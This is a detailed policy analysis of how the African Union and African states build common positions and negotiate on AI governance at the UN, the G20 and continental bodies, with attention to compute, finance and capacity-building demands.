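# The African Union in international AI governance and diplomacy

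## How African states agree on a common position on AI

The African Union (AU), based in Addis Ababa, is the continental organisation of 55 African states. When governments began to negotiate international rules for artificial intelligence (AI), the AU and its members set out to act together. They want seats in the bodies that make the rules, along with computing power, skills, finance and respect for African data and languages. Africa has few of the companies and data centres that would give it bargaining power, so most of its influence comes from how many states it has. Fifty-four AU members hold seats at the United Nations, more than a quarter of the 193 total.

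The combined weight of African states counts only when their governments ask for the same thing. A common position is a set of demands that these states have agreed to defend together in a negotiation. In 2019, African ministers asked for the first time for work towards a common position on AI.

### Who can speak for Africa

Several bodies speak for the continent, and their mandates overlap. The AU Assembly of heads of state and government is the highest. The Executive Council of foreign ministers and committees of ministers who share a portfolio rank below it. The committee on communications and ICT, which Lesotho chaired in July 2026, handles AI. The AU Commission, the permanent secretariat, drafts policy and represents the AU abroad. Its chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, presented the AU's plans at an AI summit in Kigali in April 2025. According to the African Union (2025), the presidents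 of Rwanda and Togo shared a panel with him, each speaking for his own country.

At the United Nations, African states coordinate as the African Group, whose chair changes every month. Guinea-Bissau held the chair in October 2025. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Samba Sané*, its ambassador (Sané, 2025) first aligned the Group with a speech Iraq had given for the Group of 77 and China (G77), the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, and then presented African demands on debt, tax and development finance. An African demand on AI that takes this route is negotiated twice before any rich country responds to it, first among African states and then with the Asian and Latin American members of the G77.

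Individual states also speak for themselves, sometimes from prominent positions. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, co-chairs the AI for Good Global Commission, a forty-member body that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Munga (2026) notes that the AU's infrastructure commissioner and the digital ministers of Namibia, Nigeria and Togo are also members, and sees an opening for them to coordinate.

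### From a policy text to a negotiating line

The African Union's main text on AI, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), took about five years to produce. In 2019, ICT ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh asked for a working group to study "the creation of a common African stance on AI", among other things. The ministers approved an outline in November 2023. The Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to write a full strategy. The Commission consulted online in April 2024, and the Council adopted the result in Accra that July. This history comes from the strategy.

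The adopted Strategy leaves African states to work out a common position for each negotiation. It is a development plan with fifteen action areas, ranging from farming to media literacy, and only one covers Africa's part in global AI governance. There, the AU acknowledges that Africans are often absent because most meetings are held in expensive cities in rich countries, news of them arrives late or not at all, and officials without training cannot follow some of the technical discussion. In response, the Commission is to lead Africa's participation, run a high-level coordination mechanism with member states and regional blocs, train diplomats, and hold workshops "to build Africa common positions prior to major global events".

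A recent case from outside AI illustrates the later steps. In February 2026 the Assembly adopted by consensus a decision on historical injustices against Africans, with Ghana in the lead. MyJoyOnline (2026) reported that Ghana would start talks in New York with the Caribbean states and the G77 on 20 February, and that formal consultations on a UN resolution would run from 23 February to 12 March. The heads of state had agreed on the aim and left one government to pursue it, starting with the search for allies before the drafting.

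Very little in this process binds a member state. The Strategy has no legal force, and the AU leaves each government to "domesticate" it, or turn it into national policy. A declaration is a political promise. A consensus decision of the Assembly gives a lead state real authority, but a government that later departs from the common position at the UN in New York mostly risks embarrassment. Treaties do bind the states that ratify them, but they are slow to take effect. The AU adopted the Malabo Convention, which covers cyber security and personal data, on 27 June 2014, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023 (Backer 2024, in *Communiqué*).

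### What the AU asks of the outside world

Three texts set out the continent's demands, and they are directed at Africans more than one might expect. The AU appeals to outsiders most clearly in the Strategy, where it calls on "development partners", chiefly donor governments and international agencies, to help African states build datasets, computing capacity, skills and research. It also argues for global governance that gives African countries more say in decisions affecting them. But in another passage, which a negotiator could also quote, the AU says that AI development in Africa should rely mainly on African public and private investment, so that the resulting capabilities stay sovereign.

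The Africa Declaration on AI followed in Kigali on 4 April 2025. Ministers and officials signed it, together with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies that promotes digital development. IT-Online reports that 49 AU member states signed, but AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 countries, and NUS Centre for International Law's *CIL Newsletter April 2025* (2025) also gives 52. The higher figure is more reliable because it is based on a list of named countries. That list omits three AU members: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic.

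Most of the Declaration consists of promises the signatories make to one another, including sovereign computing infrastructure in every region, affordable access for universities and start-ups, shared datasets, and an "Africa-first" approach to buying AI. Outsiders appear mainly as research partners and sources of capital.

Six weeks later, the AU Commission, Ethiopia and the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, held a policy dialogue in Addis Ababa with participants from more than 40 African countries. The closing communiqué made AI a strategic priority for the continent and committed participants to develop infrastructure, datasets, computing capacity and skills together, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (2025). That account contains no specific request to any foreign government or company.

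The figures behind these texts are loosely defined, but they consistently show a severe shortage of computing capacity in Africa. Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, told the Addis Ababa meeting in May 2025 that Africa had 1% of the world's AI computing capacity. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by an Addis Ababa think tank, repeated "about 1%" in April 2026. Data-centre capacity is a different measure, since most data centres do ordinary storage and web hosting. Munga put Africa's share of that at under 1% in July 2026, while the MIT Kuo Sharper Center gives less than 2%. Africa has 18% of the world's people. Munga also cites an estimate, in circulation since November 2024, that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists can get the computing power they need. None of these figures is precise enough to measure progress from one year to the next.

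### Compute and money: the $60 billion fund

The demand for compute, meaning the chips and data centres needed to train and use AI models, is the easiest to follow from text to text because a sum of money was later attached to it. In the Strategy of July 2024, the AU proposed a regional fund for responsible AI but did not say how large it should be. Development funds, private investors and philanthropists would pay into it, and the AU would hold two forums on financing between 2025 and 2030. Nine months later, in Kigali, this had become a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The signatories also backed an Africa AI Council, under a Smart Africa committee that the AU Commission and the UN's telecommunications agency co-chair. The AU's summary of the May 2025 communiqué includes the commitment to build compute but does not mention the fund.

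The $60 billion was never matched with contributors. News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) found in January that the fund existed largely on paper. The Declaration had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, and it did not say how governments, development banks and investors would split the cost. In April the AU Peace and Security Council, the AU's standing body on conflict, asked the Commission to speed up the creation of "an African Fund for AI", without mentioning the $60 billion. On 28 July 2026 Munga wrote that the Kigali fund was "yet to take off". That seems to be the latest published statement on the fund, and nothing suggests that money has moved since.

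The fund's size is part of the difficulty. Munga cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent falls $68 billion to $100 billion short on all infrastructure each year, so the fund would have to raise the equivalent of most of that shortfall for AI alone.

Meanwhile, smaller schemes have gone ahead separately. In February 2026, the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) announced an initiative to raise up to $10 billion by 2035, as Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026) reported. The East African Community has committed to its own regional AI fund, according to iAfrica. Some computing time has also arrived. UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026) records 1.5 million hours of use on AI chips, provided with the Italian computing centre Cineca, plus credits from Amazon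 and Microsoft. The chip time is useful, but it is equivalent to only about 170 chips running for a year.

### Whether a formal position exists

The AU already has a formal common position in a field related to AI. On 29 January 2024 its Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted the *Common African Position on the Application of International Law* (2024), which concerns states' conduct in cyberspace. Its eleven sections set out the African interpretation of rules such as sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence (a state's duty not to let others use its territory to do harm). Diplomats can consult it when they negotiate a draft UN text on cyberspace.

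Nothing equivalent exists for AI. The closest is a project that the same Council began on 13 June 2024, when it asked the Commission to study AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development, and to set up an expert advisory group. At a ministerial meeting on 20 March 2025, the Council called for a Common African Position and an African charter on AI. The Commission set up the advisory group that month, with members from Africa's regions, AU departments, the UN and think tanks. According to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*, the group has a four-year term and must report every six months. It met in Nairobi in December 2025 to plan its work, including the common position.

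On 16 April 2026, the African Union Peace and Security Council asked the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of both the study and the common position (*Communiqué*, 2026). Neither was ready 22 months after the first request, and no adopted text seems to have appeared since.

Even a finished common position might not settle who decides the AU's line on AI. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department led the work on the Strategy, while its political affairs and peace department is responsible for the common position, whose working title also covers democracy and development. In April the Council endorsed policies that support data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code, which foreign AI companies would resist. The Kigali Declaration, by contrast, was an invitation to investors. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, warn of policy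 fragmentation across the AU's institutions and want a single AI framework for all of them.

### Is a common position worth much if it binds nobody?

Elizabeth Orembo of Research ICT Africa, a digital policy institute, thinks the main problem is that the Continental AI Strategy has no legal force. In *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans*, she argues that powerful actors can take an issue to whichever forum suits them, because the European Union, the United States and China each govern AI in their own way and several international organisations have overlapping mandates. African governments negotiate with these blocs while their own national rules differ. Orembo concludes that unless a binding common framework makes the strategy the regional baseline, African states "will continue to negotiate individually with dominant regulatory blocs". Stronger powers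 can then draw governments away from the group by offering incentives to particular states.

The African Observatory on Responsible AI similarly argued in its 2026 submission to the UN that continental frameworks lack clear, enforceable mandates. It also said that initiatives tend to start from scratch, run out of funds and collapse before the next one begins.

Chiara Spiniello's *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (October 2026) puts more weight on timing. It treats the Strategy as an example of how states can voice shared priorities and coordinate positions "before international negotiations reach their final stages", and groups it with the Malabo Convention, the AU's data policy framework and African principles on free expression. The paper disputes the legal scholar Anu Bradford's picture of a digital world with American, Chinese and European centres, in which everyone else mostly receives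 rules, platforms or equipment. Spiniello does not claim that these efforts make the AU a fourth power, and accepts that control over infrastructure, agendas and concepts remains concentrated elsewhere.

The two positions overlap. Orembo also wants African delegations to arrive at the Global Dialogue, the UN's yearly meeting on AI governance, with a coordinated position that makes the AU framework a reference point. This coordination needs no treaty. Because the Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, early coordination is the only option that can affect talks already under way. The two disagree about whether states would keep to an agreement with no legal force after receiving a good private offer.

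The evidence so far favours Orembo on money. Computing time and credits have come through particular partners, one programme at a time. The states whose cooperation a bloc most needs also have the strongest incentive to act alone. By the AU's figures, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt received over 83% of funding for African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. Spiniello's case is stronger on wording, which is easier to agree on than money.

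### Telling a position from a vocabulary

African ministers and officials now share a fluent language of sovereignty, inclusion and African data. Shared language helps, but it can hide the fact that nobody has agreed what to ask for. A few signs separate the two:

- An AU organ, or the African Group itself, has adopted a text before the talks begin, with that negotiation in view.
- The text contains wording that delegates can propose, or refuse, in a draft. "Inclusive global governance" fails here, because no government opposes it. A fund with a stated size, named contributors and a seat for African states on its board would pass.
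- Somebody holds the mandate, as Ghana did in February 2026, and the African Group's line stays the same when the monthly chair changes.
- The demand turns up in the G77's statement in recognisable form.
- Governments keep to the line when it costs them something, for instance by turning down a separate deal on data or compute that undercuts it. This is the hardest sign to observe from outside and the most telling.

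The 2024 position on cyberspace easily meets the second test. Fifty-two governments signed on to the $60 billion figure for the fund, which is more backing than most AI demands have, but no government has yet said what it would pay or whom it would ask for the rest.

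## Negotiating AI texts at the United Nations

General Assembly resolutions on AI are not legally binding, but delegations negotiate them for months because an adopted text can create a new body, give the Secretary-General a task, and provide the starting wording for the next draft. The Assembly adopted four such resolutions between March 2024 and August 2025. African states took part in all four, more often as individual sponsors or members of the G77 than as a continental group.

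### What a delegation has to decide

An African diplomat can work through the African Group, through the G77 or alone. In the G77, African states have to bargain over their demands a second time, but they gain the weight of its 134 members, about 70% of the General Assembly. Speaking for a group also brought a little more time at the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026. Organisers gave group speakers five minutes and ministers three, then cut the microphone, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a transcript of the first day.

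A state that sponsors a draft resolution can usually press for changes before most other states see the text. A state that waits may be too late to amend it. The sponsors of resolution 78/311, for example, tabled their draft on 25 June 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it unchanged six days later.

The hardest choice is whether to accept consensus or hold out for more. The G77 has enough members to outvote everyone else, but doing so would be a poor way to raise money. The losing side would include most of the governments expected to pay, and the Assembly cannot order them to fund data centres abroad. Weaker language that donors will accept can therefore be more useful than strong language they have voted against, provided that the donors then act on it.

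### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The United States led resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. African governments joined the consensus.

African states were more involved in resolution 78/311, which China led. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) lists 28 sponsors, of which 14 are African: Algeria, Burundi, Congo, Egypt, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Gabon, Liberia, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They make up half the sponsors but only about a quarter of Africa's UN members. Kenya, South Africa, Ethiopia and Rwanda are not listed, although states can add their names after a draft is submitted.

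The sponsors reaffirmed the American resolution, 78/265, in their preamble and reused its language on trustworthy AI. They devoted their own resolution to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, institutions and infrastructure that a country needs to build, use and regulate AI. The UN General Assembly calls for more training, joint research and technical assistance, and for training data that reflect many languages. It mentions technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", a standard formula that lets the owner refuse. The Assembly also calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. African start-ups might benefit from that, but China, which faces American restrictions on advanced chips, had its own reasons for wanting it.

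### The Global Digital Compact

Zambia and Sweden co-facilitated the Global Digital Compact, the non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024. Facilitators chair the talks and write the successive drafts. Because all sides have to trust them, Zambia had real influence over the process but very little freedom to push African demands, so others had to push them. The African bloc and the G77 both spoke in the opening consultations, according to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024).

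In the Compact, governments decided to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They left the size, powers and funding of both to later talks, where most of the bargaining took place.

### What resolution 79/325 created

Costa Rica and Spain facilitated those talks, which lasted eight months. Kenya negotiated for the G77, so an African delegation represented 134 countries, though under a G77 mandate. The Group of 77 (2025) praised Kenya's "exemplary representation" when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025.

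Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Scientific Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The experts publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe a problem but not tell governments what to do about it. The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting.

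Neither body can make binding rules or has its own budget. The Secretary-General is to support them "within existing resources", and donors may add voluntary contributions, including travel money for participants from developing countries. Both bodies are confined to civilian AI, which is awkward for the AU because whatever its unfinished common position eventually says about AI in war will have no place in this forum.

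The G77 told the Assembly that its flexibility "should not be misconstrued as a willingness to compromise on our core priorities". Set against the adopted text, those priorities fared unevenly:

- On capacity-building, the Dialogue's agenda includes closing gaps in skills and high-performance computing, but through "existing" mechanisms.
- On nominations to the Panel, the Secretary-General gives "due consideration" to names from governments and then draws up the list himself.
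- On a clear outcome, the G77 got a co-chairs' summary, which no state negotiates. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must, however, consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance.
- On continuity, the Assembly may decide whether to keep both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

The European Union was happier with the outcome. Its speaker, from Denmark, had wanted an independent Panel and a Dialogue open to companies and civil society. In the United Nations press release on the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, he also says the two bodies will build capacity through "shared knowledge, common understanding and pooled experiences", a much less expensive form of capacity-building than the G77 had in mind.

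### The Panel's African members

The Secretary-General's list of 40 experts for appointment came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026 and passed by vote rather than by consensus. The Group of 77 (2026) backed the list and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter".

The Panel's members come from 33 countries, at least four of them African. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the Panel, mentioned Burkina Faso and Uganda when she briefed the Assembly in June, and members from Egypt and Nigeria were on stage in Geneva. No member represents a government or the AU, so a delegation cannot count the African members as African seats in a negotiation.

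They can still affect which evidence the diplomats read. In Geneva, Ressa highlighted a finding about Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". Because this finding is in the UN's own report, a demand for better African language data is harder to dismiss. But Panel member Song Haitao said the Panel's working group on governance lacked evidence from the Global South, so African conditions are probably still under-described.

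Money is a problem here too. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the other co-chair, Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, tells delegates that the Panel gained a lot from a working retreat in Madrid and asks them to help pay for more retreats.

### Following the money for capacity-building

African governments have asked for capacity-building finance at each stage, mostly through the G77. The table sets out how the wording changed.

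| Stage | Wording on money | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | The Assembly encourages the international community to "increase financing and technical assistance" | A direct appeal, with no sum, payer or date |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | "Innovative voluntary financing options" | The Secretary-General has a task, and payment is explicitly optional |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No call for new capacity-building finance | High-performance computing comes in, the appeal for money drops out |
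| Secretary-General's report, out by January 2026 | A global fund, a platform to coordinate donors, contributions in kind and a network of centres | A fund appears by name, as a proposal |
| Co-chairs' summary of the July 2026 Dialogue | Sustained investment in computing power, data and skills | The co-chairs note the calls, and nobody has committed to anything |

In January 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) still said that AI governance must come with adequate finance and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries", and welcomed the Secretary-General's report on voluntary options. By July, when Uruguay spoke for the G77 in Geneva, the group had dropped the phrase about developed countries. It asked governments to put the voluntary options into operation (Group of 77, 2026), which meant that developing countries were now requesting the voluntary approach that had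 been the donors' condition.

This may have been sensible, since a voluntary fund that exists is better than an obligation that no donor will accept. The remaining question is who will contribute, and there is little sign so far of volunteers. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI "shortly". Zimbabwe strongly supported the fund and Namibia suggested something similar, but none of the 56 speakers in the ministerial plenary pledged a sum to it.

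The network of centres has moved faster, probably because it needs less money. More than 20 states have nominated institutions to share expertise, data and computing access. Senegal's minister, speaking for the network in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (the transcript of the second day), named Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya and Rwanda among the participants and credited Kenya and Saudi Arabia with starting it. A representative of the Senegalese university that helps to run the network said that the members had agreed a framework for cooperation and were about to begin operations. For African states, this is the most concrete result of the negotiations so far, though it is much smaller than what they asked for.

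The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists persistent divides in computing power, data and skills among four areas of "emerging convergence".

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a digest of the same document, refers to "calls for greater investment" in the corresponding passage. Agreement that a gap exists is easy to get, and developing countries had it in writing as early as General Assembly resolution 78/311.

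### What African governments said in Geneva

Twenty of the 56 speakers in the ministerial plenary on 6 and 7 July 2026 were African. Mohamed Menfi, president of Libya's Presidential Council, said he would convey the views of an African country "through a unified African position", though he had no adopted AU position to present. He cited five principles adopted within NEPAD, the AU's development programme. He also compared data to natural resources, saying that Africans had refused to give up their resources and would refuse to have their data exploited.

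Lesotho's deputy prime minister aligned her country with the statements of the G77 and the African Group, and Uganda's minister also endorsed an African Group statement. Nobody delivered an African Group statement in the ministerial plenary on either day, and no published text seems to be available. The G77 statement is the closest substitute, but it sets out the G77's position rather than Africa's.

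Lesotho spoke in its national capacity, although as chair of the AU's ministerial committee it was well placed to fill the gap. Its most original proposal was a framework for turning scattered public records into data that AI systems can use. The deputy prime minister said that many African countries "do not lack data" but that their data is not in usable order.

Rwanda's minister, Paula Ingabire, was the only one of the twenty to name the Africa Declaration on AI. She asked little of outsiders, saying it was in Africa's interest "to look inwards for solutions". Her main complaint was that African companies cannot grow across borders when every market has its own rules.

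Nearly all the African speakers wanted more computing power, skills or infrastructure, but they differed more on rules. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for enforceable law at and above the national level. Mali wanted an international framework that protects each country's right to its data. Lesotho preferred to work through existing sector regulators. Malawi's minister worried about being held to standards that his country could not afford to meet, and described the choice as accepting "unacceptable risks" or being left behind. The shared demand for compute does not resolve these differences over rules, which a common position would have to do.

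### Zambia, China and the Group of Friends

Zambia's ambassador spoke immediately after the G77, on behalf of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which Zambia leads with China. Much of her statement resembled African texts. She asked for help with data centres, computing facilities and high-speed networks, for AI in many languages, and for finance to go "to where the need is greatest".

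Other passages fit Chinese interests more closely. The Group of Friends urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that breach international law and to protect the stability of global supply chains. In a debate about AI, this reads mainly as an objection to American export controls. An African government may well agree with it, but Zambia used part of a five-minute slot on a dispute between two larger powers.

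The arrangement arguably gives Zambia a hearing it would not otherwise get and a claim on Chinese help. China's industry minister told the same session that his country would use the Group of Friends to support developing countries, and promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to cut costs. The American representative instead offered to spread "the full AI stack across partner countries" through bilateral diplomacy. With two suppliers competing, a government can ask each for better terms.

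That leverage lasts only while countries can still switch suppliers. Open models help, because a country can run and adapt them itself, but chips, cloud contracts and engineers who know the system are harder to replace. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, warns of "entrenching dependence on external AI solutions", including systems trained on a country's own data. The warning applies to American suppliers as much as to Chinese ones. Zambia has kept some freedom to choose its partners, co-facilitating the Compact with Sweden in the same year that it sponsored China's resolution.

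### Capacity first or safety first

The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Dialogue. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, including civil society, academia and companies, ranked safety first, according to Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing*. So capacity-building, the African governments' main demand, has broad support among states but less among non-governmental groups.

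The split may be less deep than it looks. Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in Geneva that closing the AI divide and governing the risks are one agenda. Countries without technical expertise are exposed to the same failures as everyone else but cannot test the systems that reach them. On that view, paying to train African regulators is safety spending, though this still leaves open how to divide a limited budget between regulators and data centres.

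Civil society groups from the Global South made a different criticism. In a joint statement published before the Dialogue by CIPESA (2026), an African digital rights organisation, they said that AI's present course has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CADE reports that they want a publicly owned alternative, a "CERN for AI" modelled on the European physics laboratory, with a central hub and a network of research centres open to developing countries. This proposal goes well beyond a voluntary fund, and no African government asked for it in the ministerial plenary.

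Linda Bonyo, founder of the Lawyers Hub, an African legal technology organisation, also complained about who was able to attend. She named people who had missed the meeting because they could not get visas, and said that the average African participant had spent €2,500 to reach Geneva, while some others had spent as little as €200. Governments also had trouble getting time to speak. The Group of 77 had asked beforehand how the organisers would ensure that every delegation could speak, and on the second day the chair closed the speakers' list and apologised to those still waiting.

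Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, responded to the broader doubts about the Dialogue by saying that nowhere else can 193 countries hold this conversation, which gives it a legitimacy that smaller summits lack. He called the meeting "a start". His defence of the forum is fair, and 163 countries did send delegations, but it does little for people refused visas and doesn't address the criticism that a few companies own the technology.

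The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings", which will give the African Group wording to propose or resist. The Group's permanent missions are also in New York, so fewer of its negotiators will need a visa to attend.

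## Using the G20 seat and South Africa's presidency

The G20 has 21 members: 19 countries, the European Union and, since September 2023, the African Union. Fifty-five states share the AU's one seat, and South Africa is the only African country with a seat of its own. Africa's large number of states, its main asset at the UN, therefore gives it little influence in the G20. But the G20 adopts a text only when every member agrees, so any one member can in principle block a sentence.

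### Who sits in the AU's chair

Who represents the AU at the G20 depends on the type of meeting, under rules attached to the AU press release *AU Member States Convene to Advance Africa's 2026 G20 Priorities* (2026). At summits, the head of state who chairs the Union that year speaks, with support from the Commission's chairperson. At sector meetings, the minister who chairs the relevant AU committee leads. For AI, that would normally be the communications and ICT committee, which Lesotho chaired in mid-2026. Between meetings, an official called a sherpa negotiates on the leader's behalf. The AU's sherpa is Francisca Tatchouop Belobe, its commissioner for economic development, and a diplomat from the chairing country serves as her deputy.

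The AU's sherpas and their deputies change often. Early in 2025, Albert Muchanga was sherpa and Angola's Sara Silva was deputy, according to allAfrica. By April 2026, Belobe had replaced Muchanga, and Willy Nyamitwe of Burundi was about to replace Silva. The G20 has no permanent secretariat to provide continuity, only a "troika" of the past, present and next presidencies. African officials have to keep the institutional memory themselves, according to *Empowering Africas Voice Within the G20 Outcomes Report* (2026) from SAIIA, a South African foreign policy institute.

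After the AU joined the G20, its Assembly gave the negotiators six priorities for three years: Agenda 2063 (the AU's long-term development plan), reform of the international financial institutions, farming, the energy transition, the continental free trade area, and a combined item on credit ratings and vaccines. AI is not on the list, though a delegate who wants to raise it can point to Agenda 2063 or the Continental AI Strategy.

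Unlike a guest, which needs a new invitation from each host, a G20 member can block an agreed communiqué. China did so at a finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, North Carolina, in 2026. It withheld its support from four paragraphs, so the American hosts could issue only a chair's statement. The AU had the same power but accepted every paragraph, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has the AU successfully taken Africa's G20 baton from South Africa?* (2026). One paragraph welcomed the "successful streamlining" of the finance agenda, which had removed most of South Africa's development proposals from the year before.

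### How a G20 text is made

Officials meet in working groups and task forces and draft a text for ministers. The ministers adopt it if every member agrees. Otherwise, the chair issues a statement summarising the meeting, which does not bind any member. The sherpas then negotiate the leaders' declaration, taking what they can from the ministers' texts.

The presidency has most of its power at the start of this process. It picks the themes, creates task forces, sets the calendar and invites the guests, but it cannot make anyone agree. The Institute for Security Studies counted about 130 official meetings chaired by South Africa in 2025, 25 of them ministerial, and four ministerial meetings planned by the United States for 2026.

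During its G20 presidency, South Africa set up three task forces, including one on AI, data governance and innovation for sustainable development. That task force covered AI in public services, scientific research, deepfakes, datasets in local languages, and AI development in Africa. It held one workshop on data governance and another on deepfakes, which only some members attended. The AU worked with the UN's digital technologies office and Research ICT Africa to write a paper on data governance priorities. It also developed the AI for Africa Initiative with the South African presidency.

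The task force's ministerial meeting in Cape Town on 30 September 2025 ended with a chair's statement, published as the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025). Chair's statements were common during South Africa's presidency. The South African foreign ministry's account, reproduced in the G20 Research Group's *Successes of South Africa's G20 Presidency (Highlights)* (2025), lists twelve ministerial meetings that produced them and nine that produced negotiated texts.

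### The AI for Africa Initiative, from speech to declaration

On the day the task force met, the AU, South Africa and UNESCO held an AI for Africa conference in Cape Town. In her *Keynote Statement*, Haddadi, the AU Commission's deputy chairperson, said that full G20 membership made the AU responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". She wanted investment in computing power and connectivity, African control of African data, and AI that works in local languages. She mentioned a funding gap but gave no figure, and closed by asking for support for the Initiative.

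G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg on 22 November that expressed more support for the Initiative than the task force had, but less for the promise on compute (G20, 2025).

| Subject | The AU's case in Cape Town | Task force chair's statement, 30 September | Leaders' declaration, 22 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Initiative | A call for "expected support" | "Acknowledged" as a voluntary platform that the AU developed with South Africa | "Welcome the launch" of a voluntary platform, with no mention of who developed it |
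| Compute | Investment in computing power | "We will promote access" | "We encourage the promotion of access" |
| Training | Young Africans as "architects" of AI governance | "We will promote" talent and training | "We encourage the promotion of" talent and training |
| Data | Data as "a strategic asset" | "We will promote" good, representative datasets | "We encourage the promotion of" the same datasets |
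| Languages | AI fluent in local languages | Datasets in local languages are "essential" | No mention in the AI section |
| Finance | A funding gap, no sum | "Voluntary contributions" of money and expertise | The same wording |

The document that the chair issued uses "We will promote", which is a vague promise to act. The document that leaders adopted has more authority, but it uses "We encourage the promotion of", which leaves the action to others. The finance wording needed no softening because it was already voluntary. Neither text specifies an amount, who would pay or a deadline.

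An annex to the chair's statement encouraged technology companies to contribute to national AI development, including in places "where they extract data value". The leaders dropped all of this but kept a phrase supporting "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", which African negotiators can now quote in other forums as G20 language.

### How much the declaration is worth

President Trump boycotted the summit and Argentina had reservations about the text. Negotiators accommodated the American absence with the opening words, "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", and Argentina had the chance to state its objections at the summit. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026), in *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, call the declaration's adoption "a massive diplomatic success" and describe 23 extra hours of talks among the sherpas at the end. They wrote for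 the Institute for Economic Justice, a South African think tank that supported the presidency's negotiating team, so they saw the bargaining at first hand but are not neutral judges of it.

Ramburuth and colleagues are more critical of the declaration's contents, and call it "operationally weak" on AI. Leaders dropped wording from the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit on bridging the digital divide and including workers. They recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation, but only "alongside other relevant existing fora", which lets any government work through other forums instead. Ramburuth and colleagues also quote the law professor Danny Bradlow, who found the declaration "almost totally devoid of commitments for which states can be held accountable".

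The voluntary language partly reflects how the G20 writes. Ramburuth and colleagues count 30 uses of "voluntary" in the New Delhi text, 8 in the Rio text a year later, and 27 in the Johannesburg text. References to Africa rose from 14 in Rio to 52 in Johannesburg, though Ramburuth and colleagues think African priorities on debt still failed.

The American absence probably matters more for AI than for most other subjects. The United States is home to the companies that make most of the leading models and chips, and its government never endorsed the paragraph on African access to computing power. It also held the next presidency, so responsibility for following up passed to the government that had stayed away. Adoption was still useful because a friendlier host could later present the Initiative as something G20 leaders had already welcomed, which would not be possible if it rested only on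 a chair's statement.

### Targets, partners and money

According to the foreign ministry, the Initiative is meant to train 15,000 civil servants and 5,000 judicial staff, reach 2,000 teachers and students and 30 education policymakers in 15 countries, and launch a pan-African incubator to support 1,500 researchers. It has no target for compute. The AU and UNESCO are the named partners. Spread over the AU's 55 member states, the training for officials comes to fewer than 400 people per country.

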